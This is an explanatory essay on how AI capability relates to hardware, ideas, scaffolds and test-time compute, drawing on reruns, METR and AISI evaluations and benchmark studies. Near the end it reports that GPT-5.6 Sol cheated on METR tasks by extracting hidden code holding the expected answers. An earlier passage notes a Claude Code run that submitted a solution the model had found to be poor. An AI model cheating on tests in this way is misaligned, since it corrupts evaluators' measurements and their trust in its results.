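| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 72 |
| Extra training images, made by shifting the originals by up to a pixel | 43 |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) and simpler units | 32 |

Together the changes removed about 60% of the mistakes. They also made training take almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly twelve days instead of three on the 1989 workstation. Using seven times as many images, with no new methods, reduced the mistakes from 82 to 54, and adding the new methods reduced them to 24. Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements and concluded that reducing the mistakes much further would take a larger network and therefore a bigger computer. In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he summarised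 the results by saying that later algorithms halved the error.

Finding these improvements took much less time in 2022 than it would have in 1989. The rebuilt network trained in 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, so he could try an idea and discard it within minutes. In 1989, each variant would have taken twelve days to test, so a researcher would have needed eight months to test 20 of them one after another.

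### Neural networks on graphics cards before 2012

AlexNet, the network that set off the current boom in AI, appeared in 2012. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained it to recognise objects in photographs, using 1.2 million labelled pictures from a collection called ImageNet. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards, which are designed for video games and perform many simple calculations at once.

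Other researchers had been running neural networks on such cards for years. Tramel (2025), in *CUDA Perceptron in 2008*, traces the practice to a 2004 paper by Oh and Jung, who didn't explain how to train a network on a card. In 2006, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard trained a network entirely on one, but this was only about three times faster than using an ordinary processor. That same year, Nvidia announced CUDA, a system for using its cards for general calculation. In 2009, Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported speedups of up to 70 times using CUDA. Their network had 100 million parameters, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025), compared with AlexNet's 60 million.

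AlexNet was a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns throughout an image. In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (2009), Scherer and Behnke adapted such networks to CUDA because ordinary processors were too slow to train them on large sets of detailed pictures. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011), Ciresan, Meier and colleagues reported the best published results on three standard image tests, including an error rate of 0.35% on handwritten digits.

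Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that ImageNet came out in 2009 and received little attention for its first couple of years. Programmable graphics cards and enough labelled photographs therefore both existed about three years before AlexNet. The delay may have been shorter than that, because the cards AlexNet's creators used went on sale only in late 2010 and earlier ones had less memory. AlexNet also relied on dropout to stop it from memorising its training pictures. The Toronto group published that method, the last important idea AlexNet needed, in 2012, only months before AlexNet.

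### Hardware and ideas

Hardware can be powerful enough for an AI system before anyone has the ideas needed to build it. This gap is largest for language models. The blogger dynomight calculated whether the most powerful computer of 2005, BlueGene/L, could have trained GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could write passable paragraphs. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations. BlueGene/L, which IBM built for a nuclear weapons laboratory for $290 million, could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by November 2005. At that rate, the training would have taken about 41 days.

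The estimates of GPT-2's training that dynomight collected range from about 2 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, so training would have taken between eight days and fifteen weeks. These times assume that the computer runs at its full theoretical speed, which real training never achieves. At a third of that speed, 41 days becomes four months. One of dynomight's readers doubted that the data existed, since OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's text by following links from Reddit, a site founded in 2005. But by 2006, Google had counted the word sequences in about a trillion words from the web, far more than GPT-2 needed.

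Similar arithmetic can support much bolder claims if the budget is large enough. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) estimates that the largest model a laboratory could have trained in three months on the type of card used for AlexNet was as large as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. This would have taken 16 million cards, costing about $5 billion. The simulation assumes ideal conditions, relies on guesses for some of the card's specifications, and leaves out electricity. Each card drew about 240 watts, so the cards alone would have needed nearly four gigawatts, or the output of about four large nuclear reactors.

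Nobody in 2005 or 2012 could have used the hardware in this way, because Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and GPT-4, until 2017. dynomight argues that missing inventions are only part of the explanation, because we still need to explain why nobody made them earlier. In 1961, the United States could plan a Moon landing because engineers understood the physics and knew roughly what success would involve. In 2000, nobody knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost or how good the models might become. Progress came as cheaper computing allowed more experiments and promising results attracted more people and money, which allowed further experiments.

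If this account is right, new ideas depend on hardware, because researchers discover them by running experiments. Researchers needed computers cheap enough for thousands of people to try things that mostly failed, so a single supercomputer that could have trained GPT-2 in 2005 was not enough.

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT differs because its underlying model already existed. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had fine-tuned the chatbot from a GPT-3.5 model that finished its initial training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). The company used the same methods as for InstructGPT, a model it had released in January to follow written instructions, and added conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant.

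The people who built ChatGPT didn't regard it as a big technical advance. Heaven (2023) interviewed several of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike said outside developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman said the models scored similarly on standard benchmarks, but ChatGPT was easier to use. Schulman later told Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tested it and "no one really raved about it". By then OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, so its staff found the weaker model less exciting.

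The delay was therefore ten or eleven months, but it was mostly a delay in releasing a product, because InstructGPT had already publicly exhibited the ability to answer questions and follow instructions. The extra training did improve conversation. Liam Fedus, another of ChatGPT's developers, told Heaven that the conversational data had "a big positive impact". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT describes how excited he was to visit, while ChatGPT points out that he died in 1506. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't measure how often the two models differed.

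Outside developers could have built something similar. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that the company had kept encouraging them to build a chat product and that he had expected someone to do it. But OpenAI's rules had long forbidden many kinds of chatbot, which makes the developers' failure to build one less surprising.

TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a later interview, claims in its headline that ChatGPT could have been built much earlier, in 2018. The transformer and early methods of training models on human preferences existed by then, but there was no language model comparable to ChatGPT's, and few people had reason to pay for one. The ten-month wait is well documented, but the claim of a four-year wait assumes that a team in 2018 would have had the confidence that came from later results.

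### Reruns from 2026

Programmers have recently trained transformers on much older computers. In *ATTN/11*, dbrll trained one with 1,216 parameters on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer, to reverse a row of eight digits. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* reported on the project in March 2026. The first version would have taken about six and a half hours to train. dbrll cut this to five and a half minutes on the same hardware, roughly 70 times faster, by adjusting each layer's learning rate and rewriting the program for the machine's limited arithmetic. In *MacMind*, hammer32 trained a transformer of the same size on a 1989 Macintosh.

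These projects prove that old machines could carry out every step of the method. They provide little evidence about useful language models, since GPT-2 had more than a million times as many parameters. The projects also relied on later tools, as dbrll first checked the arithmetic with modern software and used AI tools as assistants.

Other researchers keep the hardware modern and use old data. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They compared it with a model of the same design, trained with the same amount of computing on modern web pages. The old-text model scored similarly on core language understanding and arithmetic, but did worse overall. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the overall gap. Given a few sample programs, models trained on the old text could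 even write some correct Python, but only single lines or small changes to the samples. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) also trains on historical text.

Much of the written material for a language model therefore existed by 1930, but only on paper. When Levine and colleagues trained models on text transcribed by conventional scanning software, the models learned only 30% as efficiently as they did from human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The researchers also had difficulty keeping later knowledge out of the model. The finished model contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and the researchers used two of Anthropic's 2026 models to help train it for conversation.

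A further rerun changed the chips, methods and data together. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's report that he could train a model slightly better than GPT-2 for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. The original run used 32 chips for 168 hours, and the new one used eight for about three hours. That is around 220 times fewer chip-hours, but the newer chips are rated about eight times faster. Better methods, better data and more efficient use of the chips would account for the remaining factor of nearly 30. Only those improvements could have helped someone in 2019, and only if they had known how to make them.

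### Which date a forecaster needs

Reruns tend to give dates that are too early because the programmer already knows which ideas work. The original researchers had to choose among many plausible ideas, most of which failed, and had to persuade someone to pay for the attempts. People also tend to rerun famous successes. Reruns can also give dates that are too late, since most are done by one person in a short time. For example, if dbrll had stopped at the first version, the PDP-11 would have seemed 70 times less capable.

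To predict when a system will appear, a forecaster should therefore ask what people could do with present ideas and those they are likely to find in time. Potter's imaginary team similarly gets five years to solve the remaining problems. A forecaster who relies on hardware alone assumes that the team already knows the solutions when it starts.

The hardware date is more useful for estimating how quickly AI could change after a discovery. A better method can work immediately on computers that people already own, or even on finished models, as when developers trained existing language models to reason at length before answering. But nobody can yet test ideas from 2040 on today's hardware. hippke expected future algorithms to make 100 to 1,000 times better use of 2020 hardware. However, hippke extrapolated this from chess, where a small computer turned out to be enough, whereas Karpathy's digit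 recogniser soon needed a larger one.

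## How much do better prompts, tools and scaffolds add to a finished model?

Some discoveries improve an existing model without another large training run. In 2022, Jason Wei and his colleagues at Google put a few solved problems into a model's prompt, with the reasoning written out before each answer. Following these examples, the model wrote out its own reasoning for new problems and got many more of them right. The method is called chain-of-thought prompting.

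Writing out the steps helps because a model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it produces. A model that has to answer "17 × 24 − 58" at once must do all the arithmetic before it writes the first digit. If it first writes that 17 × 24 is 408, only a subtraction remains. The method required no training, but the longer answers took up to ten times as much computing to produce.

### Compute-equivalent gain

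Ten extra points on a mathematics benchmark and ten extra points on a general knowledge quiz are not necessarily equal improvements. To make them comparable, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures each enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to raise the score as much without the enhancement. If a model trained with compute C scores the same with the enhancement as a model trained with compute C′ scores without it, the gain is C′/C.

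On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both models on 780 billion tokens, so training compute was proportional to the number of parameters, and the larger model took about 8.7 times as much (540/62). On these problems, step-by-step prompting was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of at least about 9.

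The same prompting method has very different gains on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Models | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter concatenation | Joining letters taken from several words | PaLM | More than 67 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | PaLM | About 9 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation of a short text | Anthropic, 2023 | 2 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions | Anthropic, 2023 | 1.3 |
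| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | Anthropic, 2023 | 1.2 |

Davidson and colleagues offer two explanations for the low figures. Those benchmarks involve less mathematics, so writing out steps helps less. PaLM's largest version also had too little training data for its size, which made it easier to beat. On another dataset, the calculation gave no usable figure because the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one.

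The measure also depends on how much extra training compute raises the score. If an enhancement adds g points and every tenfold increase in training compute adds s points, the gain is 10^(g/s). An enhancement that adds 10 points therefore has a gain of 10 if s is 10, but 100,000 if s is 2. A huge gain can mean that the enhancement is very good or that more training compute hardly helps on that benchmark. Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers. Combined with taking the most common of many answers, the fine-tuning had an estimated gain of 6 on GSM8K and 1.2 million on a harder mathematics benchmark. They considered some of these estimates implausible.

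Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning, where an enhancement needed it, usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. These figures probably overstate the typical benefit, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their methods do best, and the review usually kept the highest estimate for each benchmark. The review is still good evidence that an enhancement that needs little extra training compute can sometimes replace a much larger training run on the tasks it suits.

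The measure is often undefined for agents, which are models that use a scaffold to take actions. A plain language model can't browse the web however long its developer trains it, so no value of C′ exists.

### METR's experiments with scaffolds

A more direct method is to give different agents the same tasks and change one part at a time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did this in 2024 with 195 tasks, which included repairing a server, building a small website, answering difficult science questions and making rough numerical estimates. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed.

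METR first tested the base version of GPT-4, which had no post-training, in a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python programs. The model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. This improvement was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR then changed the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, rewrote the prompts, and added tools for editing files, browsing the web and viewing images. In the final version, GPT-4 generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second copy of GPT-4, which METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, selected one. The success rate rose to 38%.

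The last increase, from 30% to 38%, was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the margin of error for the difference is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, slightly more than the 8 points METR gained. The true improvement could have been anywhere from zero to about 16 points.

The first increase is probably too large, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and more work would likely have raised its 5%. But METR's staff could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, and they left out some obvious methods, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. They expected substantial room for improvement to remain. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold using the same model, so a scaffold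 can evidently hide some of a model's ability.

By 2026, companies had invested far more in scaffolds for programming. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial products that each company has optimised for its own models. In February 2026, METR tested whether these scaffolds improved a model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

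METR's default scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, are more general. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Codex is also a simple loop, but with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can start extra copies of the model to search through code or plan. Codex and Claude Code both give the model much longer instructions, including advice to keep a to-do list.

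METR compared the scaffolds by drawing many random samples from its results and recalculating the time horizons for each sample. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, very close to the 50% expected if the two scaffolds worked equally well. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

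The transcripts suggest that Codex and Claude Code didn't help because people normally use them interactively and check the work as it proceeds, while METR's tasks have no human user. At the end of many Codex runs, GPT-5 offered to do more work if the user wanted it. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's versions of both products also had some technical faults, and the test used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex.

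Some critics think results from METR's scaffolds understate what people achieve in practice. In April 2026, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that much of the improvement in AI programming during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, so a chart that leaves them out must be too low. The critics had missed the February test and added a correction when a reader pointed it out, but they still found the result surprising. Another commenter noted that scores on Terminal-Bench, a different test of agents, vary considerably with the scaffold.

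The critics also complained that METR has too few long tasks, which makes its estimates imprecise. This imprecision could also hide a moderate difference between scaffolds. A METR researcher replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every model alike, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the wide error bars suggest. The same should be roughly true of comparisons between scaffolds.

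The test probably differs from programmers' experience because it measured how long a task the model can finish alone. Claude Code may not lengthen those tasks but still save programmers a great deal of time, because it makes the model's work easy to direct and correct. That can't explain the result of *AgencyBench* (2026), which tested agents without human help on ten long scenarios. The same Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher in Anthropic's own software for building agents than in the benchmark's general scaffold. However, ten scenarios are a small sample, and the general scaffold may have suited Claude less well than ReAct does.

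### The Olympiad pipeline

A scaffold made a much larger difference in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high-school students, with six problems that each require a complete proof. After the 2025 contest, MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, published an evaluation of public models under the title "Not Even Bronze". Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then got public models to solve five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. They used no web search or other tools. Their pipeline sends a model through the following steps:

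1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put a rigorous proof ahead of a correct final answer and tell it to admit when it has only a partial result.
2. The model reviews and improves its solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models they used, could spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning in each request and almost always ran out, so this step gives it a second allowance.
3. The same model, now with instructions to act as a grader, checks the proof line by line. It reports critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps where a claim needs more justification. It must not try to repair them.
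4. The model can review this report and remove complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the proof in response to the report and returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times. It rejects a proof that still has serious faults after repeated revision.

The five checks compensate for an unreliable grader. If the grader missed an error 20% of the time and the checks were independent, the error would survive all five about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵). In practice a model may overlook the same error repeatedly, so the checks catch fewer errors than this suggests. Repeated checks also reject more good work. If the grader wrongly faulted a correct proof 10% of the time, again independently, the proof would pass all five checks only 59% of the time.

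Huang and Yang's pipeline solved the same five of six problems (83%) with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and failed on Problem 6 with all three. Huang and Yang compare this with MathArena's results, for which each model wrote 32 separate solutions to each problem and chose the most promising, which human graders then marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

Thirty-two attempts are a demanding baseline, so the difference suggests that revision matters. Huang and Yang found that most of a random sample of first drafts were poor. Choosing among 32 flawed proofs can't produce a correct one, but a model may be able to fix a flawed proof once the error is located.

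Part of the improvement may come from more computation, because Huang and Yang ran the pipeline as often as they needed to get a solution and didn't match its total computing to the baseline's. In their first experiments, they also gave Gemini hints for two problems, to use induction on one and coordinates on the other. They later got correct solutions without the hints, but with more computation. The problems might have been in GPT-5's training data, since OpenAI released it after the contest, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were already public by then.

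An independent test is more convincing. MathArena ran Huang and Yang's published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd. Writing these proofs was therefore feasible with a public model and a set of prompts, although an ordinary test of the same model gave little indication of this.

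Researchers have since trained models for the separate roles in such pipelines. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes DeepSeekMath-V2, whose developers trained one model to write proofs, another to check them, and a third to check the checker. It also describes Aletheia, which applied a similar cycle of writing, checking and revising to research mathematics. But revision isn't always necessary. The Nomos system generated many solutions, scored them and combined the results, and it was among the best on the 2025 Putnam competition for American and Canadian students.

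### Has the gap grown or shrunk since GPT-4?

Once a method works, developers can train the next model to use it without being prompted. Current models reason step by step by default, so Wei's prompt would now add little. In a 2025 exchange on the forum LessWrong, users discussed whether such training has narrowed the elicitation gap overall.

The person who started the discussion thought that companies were creating a large overhang of undiscovered capabilities by racing to build new models before they understood the existing ones. People learned most of what GPT-3 could do only after its release, and he or she expected the same to happen with current models. A tester could find everything a current model can do only by being better at elicitation than the engineers of the next several years. When a sceptic asked for a task that current models fail but could do with better elicitation, the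 same person replied that failing to think of one today is only weak evidence that none exists.

The commenter who thought that reinforcement learning had kept the gap from growing also suggested a way to estimate the remaining gap. A tester can measure a model on the kinds of task it was trained on, then cautiously assume that better elicitation would make it equally good at messier work. For example, if a model completes 80% of two-hour programming tasks but only 40% of two-hour office tasks, the tester would assume that better elicitation could raise the office figure to 80%. Another participant objected that such an estimate can't account for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

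The best evidence for a shrinking gap comes from programming. Companies earn a lot of money from it, and it suits reinforcement learning because automatic tests can score the results. On the standard benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix reported faults in real software. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%. High scores have less room to vary, but the share of failures removed by switching from the worst scaffold to the best also fell, from 30% for the older model to about 16% for the later ones.

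Part of this narrowing may come from the choice of scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lowest with SWE-agent, an early scaffold. SWE-agent with additional tools reached 49%, within five points of the best result. The Opus comparison included only that version of SWE-agent, so programmers may have stopped using bad scaffolds without the models becoming less sensitive to them. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold still made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on the same benchmark.

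Still, an elaborate scaffold seems to add little to a good simple one. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal program, reaches about 74% on SWE-bench Verified. It also describes a system that started with only a command line and automatically improved its own scaffold. Long-term memory raised that system's score by 5.6 points and tools raised it by 3.3, but changing only the main instructions, which takes the least effort, lowered it by 2.3.

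On general office and research tasks, by contrast, the scaffold can make a large difference. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He had publicly predicted that the most capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions the opposite happened among Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. This 28-point difference was the largest in the study.

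Several features of the study make that figure less certain. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser while the other two had a search tool, so the comparison mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of the structure. The other two scaffolds helped Opus by similar amounts, as we would expect if much of the gain came from the search tool. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, and a model that can plan in its own reasoning may need less help from a planner. The 28 points exclude runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The difference for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

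Tasks on websites also seem sensitive to the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely results from different scaffolds agree on which models are best. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research results using the original code, but 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, where they carry out tasks on real websites. The website estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from nearly zero to 0.58.

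One participant in the LessWrong exchange gave running a business as an example of a task on which models remain poorly elicited. Anthropic had let a Claude model manage a small shop. The model made many mistakes, and Anthropic thought better prompts and easier-to-use tools would fix many of them. Far fewer people have worked on scaffolds for shopkeeping than on Claude Code. Another participant pointed out that models may be worse at operating ordinary computer programs than at writing code, in which case their mistakes aren't evidence of hidden ability. Only a better scaffold that succeeded with the same model could settle the question.

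Many of the largest published differences also come from using an unsuitable scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. A careless tester could therefore miss half of what the model can do, but this doesn't imply that a careful tester, who already uses SWE-agent, would miss nearly as much. The elicitation gap that matters to a forecaster is the difference between the best scaffold people have tried and the best one they could build, and comparisons of existing scaffolds can only give a minimum for it.

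One participant proposed a more direct test: whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago, with the best possible elicitation, could match today's. In mathematics, Huang and Yang came close to showing that an older model could. Their pipeline brought Gemini 2.5 Pro to the gold-medal standard that Google DeepMind had announced for an advanced version of Gemini at the same Olympiad. The evidence from programming suggests the opposite. In the same minimal scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, scored 76.8%. That 24-point gap is larger than the gap between the worst and best scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

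## How much does the compute allowed in a test change what a model shows?

Huang and Yang's Olympiad pipeline got better proofs out of public models, but it also let the models use much more computing. Evaluators use the terms "inference compute" and "test-time compute" for the computing that a finished model uses on a task, and they usually count it in tokens. Most tests cap it with a token budget to keep costs down.

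In a July note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) describes a model by a curve, s(x), which gives its score when it may use an amount x of tokens, money or time. An ordinary benchmark result is one point on that curve. One score is enough if the curve has levelled off by that point, but if it is still rising, the score partly reflects how much the tester let the model use.

### One long attempt or many separate ones

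A model can use a large compute budget on a single long attempt, in which it explores, tests its work and fixes mistakes. A long attempt produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces the older text with a summary (compaction). The tester can instead divide the same budget among many attempts that each start from scratch.

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

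1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A test that allows 100 attempts would therefore probably reveal an ability that a single attempt would almost always miss.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using it on an average over many tasks can give badly wrong answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Overall, it succeeded about half the time. Extra attempts would mostly help with the mixed third, which limits the total solved to about two thirds, unless the model has a small chance of solving some of the tasks it failed in every METR run. Applying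 the formula to the average success rate would instead predict that six attempts at each task would solve 98% of them.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared long and short attempts directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, using a ReAct scaffold with compaction and allowing 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, while in the other five it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

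McFadyen and colleagues used these runs to calculate how well the models would have done if a fixed total budget had been spent on one long attempt or on ten attempts a tenth as long. On average across the models, the ten short attempts did better on every benchmark. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

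Short attempts work only if each is long enough to make progress on the problem. Ten short attempts began to outperform one long attempt at a total of about 219,000 tokens on *Humanity's Last Exam*, but at more than 9 million on FrontierMath. The three newest models solved more FrontierMath problems with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Results kept improving with more tokens throughout that range, but this paper also finds a crossover, beyond which the systems gained more from starting again than from continuing. According to joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR's staff were sure that scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, would soon level off. Single attempts did tend to level off, but taking the best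 of more and more attempts kept raising the score.

### Recognising a success

One success among a hundred attempts is useful only if somebody can identify it, which is easy for a program that has to pass automatic tests and hard for a business plan. METR's note cites a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, who had models answer the same problems thousands of times. The share of problems with at least one right answer kept growing with the number of attempts. Where no automatic checker existed, common ways of choosing an answer, such as majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

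McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if the model then replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 9 points when it was not. A model doesn't get this feedback when someone asks it a new question without an answer key.

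A checker's errors accumulate over repeated attempts, as successes do. If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of N wrong answers is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at 1%, a hundred attempts at an impossible task would produce at least one apparent success 63% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues used a language model to judge answers to *Humanity's Last Exam*, so they checked its judgments against two stronger models. The judge had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, false successes could add at most half a percentage point over ten attempts, far less than the 19-point gain.

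McFadyen and colleagues' check is less reassuring for HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against lists of criteria written by doctors. Allowing ten short attempts raised the share of tasks on which a model reached the pass mark from 50% to 78%. The judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where full marks is 1. The researchers argue that these errors cancel because the judge scores too high about as often as too low. But when one pass in ten attempts is enough, a single score that is too high can turn a failure into a success, and scores that are too low on the other attempts cannot reverse it. Some of the gain may therefore come from the judge's errors.

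Cheating can distort the result much more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

### Budgets of up to 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published the results of giving models unusually large budgets on their private cybersecurity exercises. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used some form of compaction. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than models released earlier. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved with a budget of 10 million tokens but were solved when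 it grew to 50 million.

AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over log₂(50/2), or 4.64, doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the success rate would be about 10% at 4 million tokens, 16% at 8 million and 21% at 16 million.

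Each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last. Doubling the budget from 2 to 4 million tokens adds 2 million, while doubling it from 25 to 50 million adds 25 million. If the pattern continued, a 50% success rate would require about 660 million tokens per attempt. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

A tester can't tell from these averages whether the longer attempt is a good use of money. One attempt with 50 million tokens has the same price as 25 attempts with 2 million each. If the model had a 5% chance of solving each task with 2 million tokens, 25 attempts per task would solve 72% of the tasks, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. But if it always solved the same 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and never solved the others, 25 attempts would still solve only 5%. The tester needs results for individual tasks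 to distinguish these cases.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If attempts are independent and each costs c and succeeds with probability p, the cost per success averages c/p. Suppose a model succeeds 4% of the time when each attempt costs $2, 40% at $10 and 45% at $30. The cost per success is then $50, $25 and $67, respectively. It falls at first because very short attempts rarely finish, then rises because the extra money mostly goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both saw this pattern on difficult exercises.

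AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to avoid paying for unproductive tokens. That budget makes sense for someone who wants the work done cheaply. But a test limited to it can miss abilities, since the $30 attempts in the example solve tasks that the $10 attempts do not.

AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit were affordable, costing about $10 each on average and always less than $60. But at that average, ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost around $10,000 per model, and evaluators have many models to test.

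### How a token cap changes the time horizon

To estimate a time horizon, METR first finds out how long each task takes human experts, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's 50% horizon, we can write the curve as

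P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is one half.

For example, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.8, so the model would have roughly a 29% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

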